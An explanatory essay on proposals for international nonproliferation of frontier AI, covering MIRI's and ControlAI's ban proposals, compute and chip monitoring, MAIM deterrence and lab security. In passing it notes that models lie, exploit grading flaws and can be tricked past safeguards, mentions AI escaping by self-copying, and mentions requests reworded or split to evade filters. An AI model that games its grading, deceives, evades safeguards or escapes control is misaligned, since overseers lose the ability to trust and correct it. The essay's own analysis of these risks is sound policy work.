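# AI safety advocates who call for international nonproliferation of frontier AI

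## What nonproliferation means when applied to AI

Nonproliferation is the effort to stop a dangerous capability, or the means of building it, from spreading to those who lack it. The term comes from nuclear policy, but several AI safety advocates have applied it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. ControlAI, a campaign group, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, want every government to ban building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the same demand in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect the leading states to continue developing AI, but they want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and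 other rogue actors. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that American AI companies must secure their secrets before China steals them.

### The bargain in the nuclear treaty

The comparison is based on the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, signed in 1968 and in force since March 1970. It has 190 parties according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*, or 191 including North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

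The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five members that qualify are the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. They promise in Article I not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help any other state make them. Every other member promises in Article II not to build or acquire nuclear weapons or seek help in building them.

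Article III requires each non-nuclear state to negotiate an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verify that no fissionable material, such as enriched uranium or plutonium, moves from peaceful uses into weapons. It also bars members from supplying a non-nuclear state with fissionable material, or with equipment specially designed to produce it, unless IAEA safeguards cover the material. This supply rule is the most suggestive clause in the treaty for AI because it extends controls beyond finished weapons to the materials and equipment used to make them.

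In exchange, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits members to share equipment and know-how. Article VI obliges all members, in practice especially the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards disarmament. The exchange is lopsided because inspectors check that the non-nuclear states abstain, while Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament and appoints nobody to verify it. Any member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

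The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has done well at limiting the spread of weapons. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls its record "by historical standards, impressive", with far fewer nuclear-armed states than analysts in the 1960s thought possible. India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining the treaty, and North Korea built them after leaving.

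The NPT is a precedent for limiting the number of nuclear-armed states, but it has not made the original five give up their weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no successor. In May, the NPT's five-yearly review conference ended without an agreed outcome for the third time running. The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran, but the five nuclear-weapon states had already forced out language calling on them to begin disarmament talks, according to Chatham House. UN Press' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters those states were wrong to assume others would keep forgoing nuclear weapons while they neglected their own side of the bargain.

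### Chips, weights and algorithmic secrets

To train a model, a developer uses many specialised chips to adjust billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The developer also needs methods for getting as much capability as possible from each calculation, and the unpublished methods are called algorithmic secrets. A nonproliferation regime for AI could try to control the chips, the weights or the secrets, but the nuclear comparison fits some of these much better than others.

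The unit for measuring a training run is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train its model Grok 4, the largest known run at the time of the estimate. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, rates the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, at 990 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one H100 would need about 16,000 years to do the arithmetic for Grok 4, and 100,000 of them running continuously would need about two months. The draft measures hardware of every make in "H100-equivalents", where one H100-equivalent is any quantity of computing hardware with the capacity of one H100.

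Chips on this scale are hard to hide. MIRI's Aaron Scher (2025) points out in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that one H100 draws about as much power as an average home. A data centre with 50,000 of them therefore uses as much as a town. The supply chain is also narrow. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement. Scher guesses that about three factories in the world produce all the core processors in these chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites earlier researchers who called computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Fissile material has the same properties, which make the IAEA's work possible.

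The comparison with nuclear technology has limits. Power stations mostly run on uranium enriched far below weapons grade, and inspectors can measure the difference. Chips have no comparable physical difference, because the same H100 can help train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. Governments own the world's nuclear weapons, while private companies build most AI and buy most of the chips. Chips are also not scarce in the way plutonium is. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That capacity is still geographically concentrated. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put 72% of the computing power delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. But in an earlier issue of the same newsletter, Stewart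 (2026) reported trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

Model weights can be copied. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner describes a finished model as "a large file of numbers on a server". A thief who copies the file gets what the developer spent a fortune to make, and the theft may go unnoticed because the developer still has the original. Aschenbrenner compares this to the Nazis receiving an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (these are open-weight models), and nobody can recall the copies once thousands of people have saved them. Before release, though, a company can keep the weights on a few guarded servers.

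Algorithmic secrets are scattered through code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The report, from the research organisation RAND, lists 44 ways for an adversary to get at them. Many of the secrets are compact enough to pass on in conversation. The experts RAND consulted rated human routes, such as informants and careless talk, as highly feasible even for weak adversaries. Aschenbrenner is more hopeful, because he thinks that only dozens of people at a given company need the key details of a given breakthrough, and that the company could vet and monitor them.

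Nuclear policy also has a history of guarding ideas. The physicist Leo Szilard pressed colleagues to stop publishing on fission in 1939 and 1940, and the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 treated knowledge about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thought of it. But a state that learns how a bomb works still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas in AI, knowledge can partly replace computation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. If that pace held, a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take little more than 10²⁴ in four years. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold, according to an estimate that Scher, Abecassis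 and colleagues (2025) cite in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

A limit written in FLOP goes out of date, and it only approximates a model's capability. Lawmakers have used such limits as a first filter because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on training runs above 10²⁶. No model in Epoch AI's data passed 10²⁶ FLOP until Grok 3 in February 2025. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed mostly start lower, between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and many provide for regular revision.

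The FLOP count is also a poor guide to which model is best. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a December post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, at most a fifth of Grok 4's total. A commenter added that Anthropic's statement covered some models that had advanced the frontier.

### Forbidding it to everyone, or denying it to others

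Advocates use the word nonproliferation for two policies that require very different things of powerful states. Prohibition bars everyone from having the capability, including those closest to developing it, while denial lets those who already have it keep it and stops others from getting it. The NPT is a policy of denial that includes a promise of eventual prohibition in Article VI. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons are prohibitions, under which no state may lawfully own the weapons.

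The right policy depends on what makes advanced AI dangerous. If the problem is that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, it matters little who builds it, and exempting the United States or China would defeat the purpose of a ban. Scher contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which give their owner an advantage over rivals, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its owner along with everyone else. On that view, the leading states would give up nothing worth having, so they would not need special status to persuade them to agree. If the problem is instead what a terrorist group or hostile government would do with a powerful but controllable system, it makes more sense to control who gets access, because a ban on everyone would give up the benefits needlessly.

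ControlAI and MIRI advocate prohibition. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) aims to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, and the group's founder, Andrea Miotti, renewed the call in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). MIRI's draft agreement would bind the United States and China first, then all other countries. MIRI says it modelled the opening article on Article I of the NPT, but the two are similar mostly in form. The five nuclear powers promised not to share weapons they already had, whereas MIRI's text would have the leading states promise not to build superintelligence at all. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in their annotated draft that the NPT contains an existing threat, while their treaty is meant to prevent a new one. They cite the protocol banning blinding laser weapons as a precedent for prevention.

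The NPT sorts states by whether they had caused a nuclear explosion, an unmistakable event, before a certain date. AI development has no equivalent event, which makes a prohibition harder to put into practice. Nobody knows which training run would produce a superintelligence, and Scher likens the situation to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. The proposed bans therefore begin well short of superintelligence, at levels of computation that their proponents hope are safe.

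The bans would also restrict access to AI hardware for countries that don't join. Scher and colleagues use the word nonproliferation mainly for measures against countries outside their agreement, beginning with export controls on chips and the machines that make them. Yudkowsky and Soares's draft would let only members own hardware that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. This restriction would give governments a reason to join, much as access to civilian nuclear technology did under the NPT.

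In *Superintelligence Strategy*, nonproliferation is a policy of denial, meant to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on threats of sabotage to deter the great powers from bidding for dominance. The great powers would keep their AI programmes, as the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty kept their bombs.

Aschenbrenner fits the label least well. He warns that poor security is "proliferating" America's most powerful future weapon to Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the security measures he wants for weights and secrets would keep it from them. But his main concern is a race with China, and a single country would impose the measures in *Lock Down the Labs* on its own companies, without a treaty, inspectors or any offer to the countries shut out. He wants the United States to be one or two years ahead, partly because he thinks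 a lead of only a month or two would leave no time to make the technology safe. Any deal with China would come after that lead was secure. Scher and colleagues therefore list him among those who would "race ahead while slowing opponents", which their own agreement is meant to prevent.

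## Proposals to bar every country from building superintelligence

The case for a universal ban starts with how developers make AI. Training sets a model's weights automatically, so developers don't write its goals in code, and nobody can read the weights well enough to explain a particular choice or predict how the model will act in unfamiliar situations. Scher and colleagues conclude that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence goals that leave room for people. Such a system might kill everyone to stop humans from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* likewise describes humanity as on an uncontrolled path towards AI that threatens its extinction. Both groups want the ban to cover every country because the danger is the same whoever builds the system.

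As evidence, Scher and colleagues point to easier problems that developers have not solved. Users can still trick models into giving answers that developers tried to block, and models sometimes lie or exploit flaws in how developers grade their work. Harder problems may appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake. These failures show that current methods are unreliable, but not that extinction is likely. Scher and colleagues hold that a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences, in which 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

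### ControlAI's three phases

ControlAI's plan grew out of two proposals from 2023. Miotti, Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across all kinds of mental work.) The consortium's member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Miotti and Akash Wasil then drafted a treaty centered on a global compute cap, a limit on the computation anyone may use to train a model.

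*A Narrow Path* combines the laboratory and the cap, but begins with national law. In Phase 0, "Safety", countries would immediately pass laws and set up regulators to enforce the 20-year ban. In Phase 1, "Stability", they would create international institutions to keep those controls from collapsing because of rogue developers or rivalry between states. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", they would use the time gained to work out how to build powerful AI that stays under human control. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti said this would require a mature science of intelligence that lets developers predict precisely what future systems will be able to do, which they cannot do now.

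Phase 0 sets four conditions:

- No AI may improve other AIs, since a system that speeds up AI research could outpace any regulator.
- No AI may be capable of escaping its environment, for example by copying itself to computers that its developer does not control.
- No AI may be "unbounded", meaning that its developer cannot establish in advance the limits of what it will do.
- Developers and data centres above set sizes need licences, which lets regulators hold down the general capability of models.

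The joint laboratory reappears in Phase 1 as the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). It would do the advanced research that companies and governments could no longer do alone. On ControlAI's premise, a jointly owned superintelligence would be as dangerous as a private one, so GUARD would have to avoid building one until the science of Phase 2 was ready.

When ControlAI posted *A Narrow Path* on LessWrong, one reader liked the other conditions but objected to the ban on AIs improving AIs, which the reader thought would add little protection and be either too unpopular to enact or too weak to be useful. ControlAI replied that the rule covers only "found systems", which developers obtain through mathematical optimisation, and not software that people write by hand. A commenter then pointed out that nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, is a found system, so the definition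 exempts very little of the AI industry's work. Programmers already use chatbots to write code, and on a strict reading the rule would stop a chatbot from helping with the program that trains its successor. ControlAI may intend this, given its fear of self-improving systems, but the rule would then be a much larger intervention than it suggested in its reply.

Another reader raised a problem with the licences. Regulators can monitor large data centres, but this does little to stop researchers from finding better algorithms. MIRI's draft agreement is meant to address this problem.

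### MIRI's route to a draft agreement

For most of its history, MIRI did technical research on aligning AI, which means getting it to pursue the goals its makers intend. In a strategy update in January 2024, it announced that it no longer expected this research to succeed in time and would put policy and public communication first. Its communications strategy of May 2024 set the goal of convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI's governance researchers also called for an "off switch", the ability to monitor frontier development and restrict it if necessary. They argued that governments could build this before deciding whether to use it, and that even governments that doubted AI threatened human extinction might want it as a defence against terrorism.

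In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares proposed specific limits in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They would gather all the computing power that could train or run more powerful AIs into places where observers from several treaty powers could monitor it. Because nobody knows how much is safe, they suggested a low limit of eight of the most advanced AI chips (GPUs) from 2024. It would be illegal for anyone to keep more than that without international monitoring.

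According to the If Anyone Builds It website, members of both houses of Congress had asked for concrete legislation. MIRI's governance team drafted a treaty in response, which the site presents as a starting point that may contain "foolish mistakes". MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* raises the book's limit from eight chips to 16, which a note describes as likely to be safe for some time yet. It would also create an International Superintelligence Agency under a 15-member council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. Most decisions would need only a majority.

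The agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 keeps the same limits on training and chips but changes who is in charge. Its Executive Council starts with only the United States and China, and acts only when both agree. Other powerful states might join later. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects which countries hold power and makes the rules easier to revise, because few governments have to consent. The drawback is that either country can block almost any decision.

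### The limits on training

A Coalition Technical Body would run the system day to day under the Executive Council. The body's director-general could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Anyone could train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to submit its training code and give the technical body supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the training run in writing before it started, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, though the technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

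A lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of an existing model. It mainly targets models from before the agreement. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are open-weight, so governments could not stop people from running them, but they could stop anyone from making large improvements to them. People could also keep using existing versions of services such as ChatGPT.

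These limits are well below the frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the ceiling, and Grok 4 took about 500 times the ceiling. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for a cap below what states already have. It obliged the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

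The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because no inspector could show that a half-finished model would meet that definition, the draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

### Finding and watching the chips

Members would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Companies could keep ownership of their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

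The limit on chips fits the limits on training because someone with an undeclared cluster just under the chip limit could reach the monitored range fairly easily but would need years to reach the banned one. If a developer uses half of each H100's capacity of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, sixteen chips perform 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. They reach 10²² FLOP in about two weeks and 10²⁴ in about four years. Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days and two years because they assume a less precise number format that doubles the chip's speed.

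The next table repeats this calculation for larger clusters. Its last column gives the time by which Scher and colleagues expect authorities to have registered clusters of each size.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | Day 10 |
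| 100 | 2 days | 8 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | Year 2 |

The smallest clusters would miss the 120-day deadline by a wide margin, but they would still be approaching 10²⁴ FLOP, or only just reaching it, when the authorities found them. Clusters of around 1,000 chips are a harder problem, because they could cross the ceiling in about three weeks and Scher and colleagues are unsure how easily anyone could find them.

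Once the chips are in declared facilities, inspectors would have to work out what the chips are being used for. They could use cameras, measure power consumption or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, since training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. If the technical body could not verify what a facility was doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off. New chips would be monitored from the factory onwards, and the Executive Council could cap annual production to prevent countries from stockpiling chips before leaving the agreement.

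The system is vulnerable if a state hides a site altogether. Any member could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious location, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's call. But the council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. MIRI's treaty for the book required only a majority. To find hidden sites, the November draft relies instead on American and Chinese intelligence services, which would receive all the technical body's information, and on whistleblowers, whom members would have to protect and offer asylum.

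### Why the ban extends to research

Better algorithms would steadily weaken these limits. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues also assume, a job that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years. The 16 chips that needed four years for it would then finish in two weeks, and a single H100 would finish in under eight months. An ordinary home computer, which according to MIRI has between a tenth and a third of an H100's capacity, would take roughly two to six years.

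If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the computation needed to match DeepSeek-R1 would have dropped below the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP by about spring 2026. The technical body could keep lowering the limits, but it would eventually have to monitor people's home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were. Another advance as large as the transformer could also make the limits useless without warning.

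They would therefore restrict research into better general-purpose training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways of spreading a training run across many small sites. The technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which it would monitor, and "prohibited" research, which nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish. Research on specific applications such as drug discovery would remain legal. The earlier treaty text on the book's website restricted all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, but the later draft covers such work only if it would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect.

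Members would verify the research ban by keeping track of researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred are critical to frontier development. American and Chinese officials could interview them, follow where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This might expose a large secret programme, but Scher and colleagues concede that a small team exploring a different approach to AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

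The draft also leaves a gap in its coverage of how people use existing models. Scher and colleagues judged that, as of August 2025, these models could not substantially advance AI research on their own, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Far more capable models are now in use. If that judgement no longer holds, inspectors would also have to examine what models do for their users, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive and perhaps impossible.

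### Enforcement, withdrawal and the end of the halt

A member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could take "protective actions". It would normally have to try trade sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. As a last resort, it could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and why, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat ended. Other members would agree not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025 as precedents. They spell out the threat because they think a clear warning deters better than a vague one.

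Each member would decide for itself when to act, and the Executive Council would review the action afterwards. The council works by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding that its own attack was unjustified. The safeguards would constrain smaller states more than the two powers most able to use force.

A country could leave the agreement on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this is stricter than the withdrawal terms they could find in earlier treaties. A country that kept its chips would face the same threat of force as any other country outside the agreement. They mention but did not include stronger guarantees, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters.

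The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the halt once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and experts agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They would also want strong controls against misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build it. Meeting these conditions could take decades. Some researchers hope for a much shorter pause in which AI systems do the alignment research. MIRI's team answers that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and systems strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous.

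### Holdout states and authoritarian misuse

A ban that only cautious countries obeyed would not prevent superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, another country would probably reach today's frontier within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues argue that the two powers together have enough influence to bring in nearly everyone else. The coalition could refuse to sell chips to countries outside it and cut off their access to rented computing power. It could use sanctions and protective actions against governments that still refused to join.

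Taiwan, the home of TSMC, is a special case because China would object to its joining the agreement as a state. Scher and colleagues would copy Taiwan's arrangement under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan does not belong to that treaty, but it declares itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

These inducements work best on states that want chips for ordinary commercial purposes. They work less well on a government that believes superintelligence would make it dominant and does not share MIRI's view that superintelligence would be fatal. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason for keeping military action available.

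They also accept that governments could abuse the agreement. It would centralise computing power, monitor training runs and track researchers, all of which would be useful to an authoritarian state. They propose to limit the danger by defining the new powers narrowly, placing them under multilateral control and making their use transparent. But their main reply is that the present course is worse, because if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world.

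This reply assumes that someone could control a superintelligence, which MIRI considers unlikely if it is built with present methods. It may still persuade people who think control is achievable and worry about who would have it. People who accept MIRI's premise face an easier comparison, between government abuse and extinction. The reply is least convincing to people who doubt that superintelligence is close, because the surveillance would begin within months, while the concentration of power it is meant to prevent might never happen.

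## Proposals to keep advanced AI from terrorists and rival states

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that the leading states would agree to a worldwide ban, since it would oblige them to stop work that they expect to make them stronger. Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that governments see AI as a way to military dominance and that voluntary pauses by companies cannot change this. Their plan therefore combines deterrence between the great powers with controls on what rogue actors can get.

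### Chips, weights and safeguards

AI could supply expertise that terrorists lack, such as how to engineer a pathogen or break into the computers that run a power grid. Threats of retaliation do little against a group with no territory or population to protect, so Hendrycks and colleagues would keep advanced AI out of such groups' hands. They think the great powers could cooperate on this because they all want to keep AI from terrorists. The United States benefits when Russia keeps track of its fissile material, since terrorists might get any that Russia loses. Likewise, the United States and China would each benefit if the other kept track of its AI chips.

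Hendrycks and colleagues call this tracking "compute security". Governments would record who owns each high-end chip, monitor shipments, inspect data centres and watch them around the clock with tamper-evident cameras. They would punish smugglers more heavily and verify that owners had scrapped the chips they reported as obsolete. Chips could also have features that help confirm their location, such as timing how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server in a known place. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Some of these features need only an update to the chip's built-in software, not a hardware redesign.

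A location check would catch a chip that a buyer had secretly resold abroad, but not a terrorist renting time on a chip that had never moved. Compute security is also better at stopping a group from training a model than from running one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per 750 words or so. A group that stole the weights would avoid nearly all the expense.

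Hendrycks and colleagues also want AI companies to practice information security, which means guarding model weights against theft. They compare the safeguards they would add to models to the screening of DNA orders. Companies that make DNA to order can check each requested sequence against known pathogens and refuse a match. Similarly, AI companies could train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they could filter questions and answers and block users who seem to be planning an attack. Screening is easier for DNA because a customer has to specify the exact sequence, while someone asking a chatbot for help can reword the request or split it into innocent-looking parts. The safeguards also depend on information security, since a thief who has the weights can run the model without the company's filters.

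### Sabotage as a restraint on great powers

Tracking AI chips would not stop the United States or China from building superintelligence, because they own most of the chips. Hendrycks and colleagues expect fear of sabotage to restrain them. If the United States built a superintelligence on its own, it might be able to dominate China and Russia, perhaps even by disabling their nuclear weapons. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Its rivals would have reason to stop the project early in either case. They could start by covertly corrupting training runs, then move on to cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres. The United States would hold back because it would expect this response.

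Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the great powers are already close to it. To make it more stable, they recommend that states tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside. These measures are meant to buy time. Hendrycks and colleagues want careful supervision and no race if people ever allow AI systems to design their own successors without human direction.

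*Superintelligence Strategy* puts security against terrorists ahead of security against superpowers, partly because of MAIM, its proposal that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Such threats can deter superpowers but mostly not terrorists, so theft by terrorists is the more urgent problem. It is also easier to prevent. Many researchers at American AI companies have family or roots in rival countries, and many others would fail to get a security clearance. Keeping out Chinese intelligence might mean losing these researchers, which would slow American AI development. Oscar Delaney's December 2025 review, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that supporters of MAIM might want companies to avoid the highest level of security, because rivals who can see into a project and disrupt it with a cyberattack have less need to bomb it.

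Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an "AI Manhattan Project", a crash programme by the American government to build superintelligence. Its data centres would be easy to find and attack, and slow and expensive to protect. Rivals would also understand what the project was for. In their view, the programme would bring on the sabotage that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is supposed to make unnecessary.

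### Delaney's objection

Delaney and Peter Wildeford had already argued in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence work. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a rival may never see a clear moment to act. They also point out that the victim of an attack could rebuild its data centres or move its training elsewhere. The attacker would risk a much larger war. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike would be even riskier, because American commanders seemingly could not tell whether an incoming Chinese long-range missile carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead.

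In his review, Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he sees a 60% chance that it would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that MAIM correctly describes what states will do. These are one analyst's guesses, but the theory needs all three steps to hold, so even an 80% chance for each would give only about 51%.

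In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that MAIM works by pre-emption, like American efforts to stop Iran from getting the bomb, so the comparison with nuclear retaliation is misleading. They argue that a state that disrupts a project before it succeeds does not need weapons that could survive a first strike, and that its sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who was responsible. They also propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems carries out AI research with no human involvement. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene.

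This answers the points about retaliation and attribution, but the red line is still a problem. If AI systems do a tenth of a company's research one year and half of it the next, the company can approach full automation without a sudden change that a rival could notice. MIRI's David Abecassis has also argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* concludes that the regime would need changes to meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

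RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues also object that a state would lose its AI programme whether it gave in to the threat or defied it, so it might as well risk defying it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow a determined state, which would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and would show others how far that state was willing to go. But protection could make matters worse because, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out, if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left.

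### Whether the controls need deterrence

These objections mostly don't weaken the case for controls on rogue actors. A terrorist group is dangerous whether or not China would sabotage American data centres, and tracking chips or guarding weights makes an attack harder in either case. Wildeford and Delaney support the nonproliferation measures but reject the prediction that MAIM will hold.

Two parts of the plan do depend on the threat of sabotage, though. The first is cooperation between rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that governments would hurry to let each other inspect data centres without a strong reason, and they expect the threat to give them one. Without it, each country could still track its own chips but might not let others check. The second is the decision to settle for terrorist-proof security. If nothing deters China from using stolen weights to overtake the United States,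 the United States has much more reason to keep Chinese spies out. Aschenbrenner starts from that problem.

### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the labs

In *Lock Down the Labs*, published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner argued that American companies were in effect handing their most valuable research to China. Thousands of people had access to important secrets, with almost no background checks, and some of them talked about their work at parties in San Francisco. Even Google, which he thought probably had the best security, had missed a theft. According to an American indictment, an employee pasted source code into Apple Notes, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Aschenbrenner expected much more serious attempts at theft once the Chinese government understood what AI could do.

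He feared the theft of a future model that could do AI research by itself. China could run many copies of it and quickly catch up, and the United States and China would then have to rush through the most dangerous stage of development. He was not very worried about the theft of GPT-4, because China would gain little from one ageing model. Protecting the future model would require new hardware and differently designed data centres, which take years to develop, so he wanted work on weight security to begin at once.

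Algorithmic secrets needed protection even sooner, because researchers were already inventing the methods for those future models, and a thief could apply a stolen method to every model trained afterwards. Aschenbrenner predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months unless security improved.

Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithmic progress lets developers get about 3.2 times as much from the same chips each year (half an order of magnitude). With two years of stolen secrets, a Chinese company with 10,000 chips could therefore match one using the old methods on 100,000 chips. He guesses that American export controls make computation about three times as expensive for Chinese companies. By his figures, one year of stolen secrets would cancel that out.

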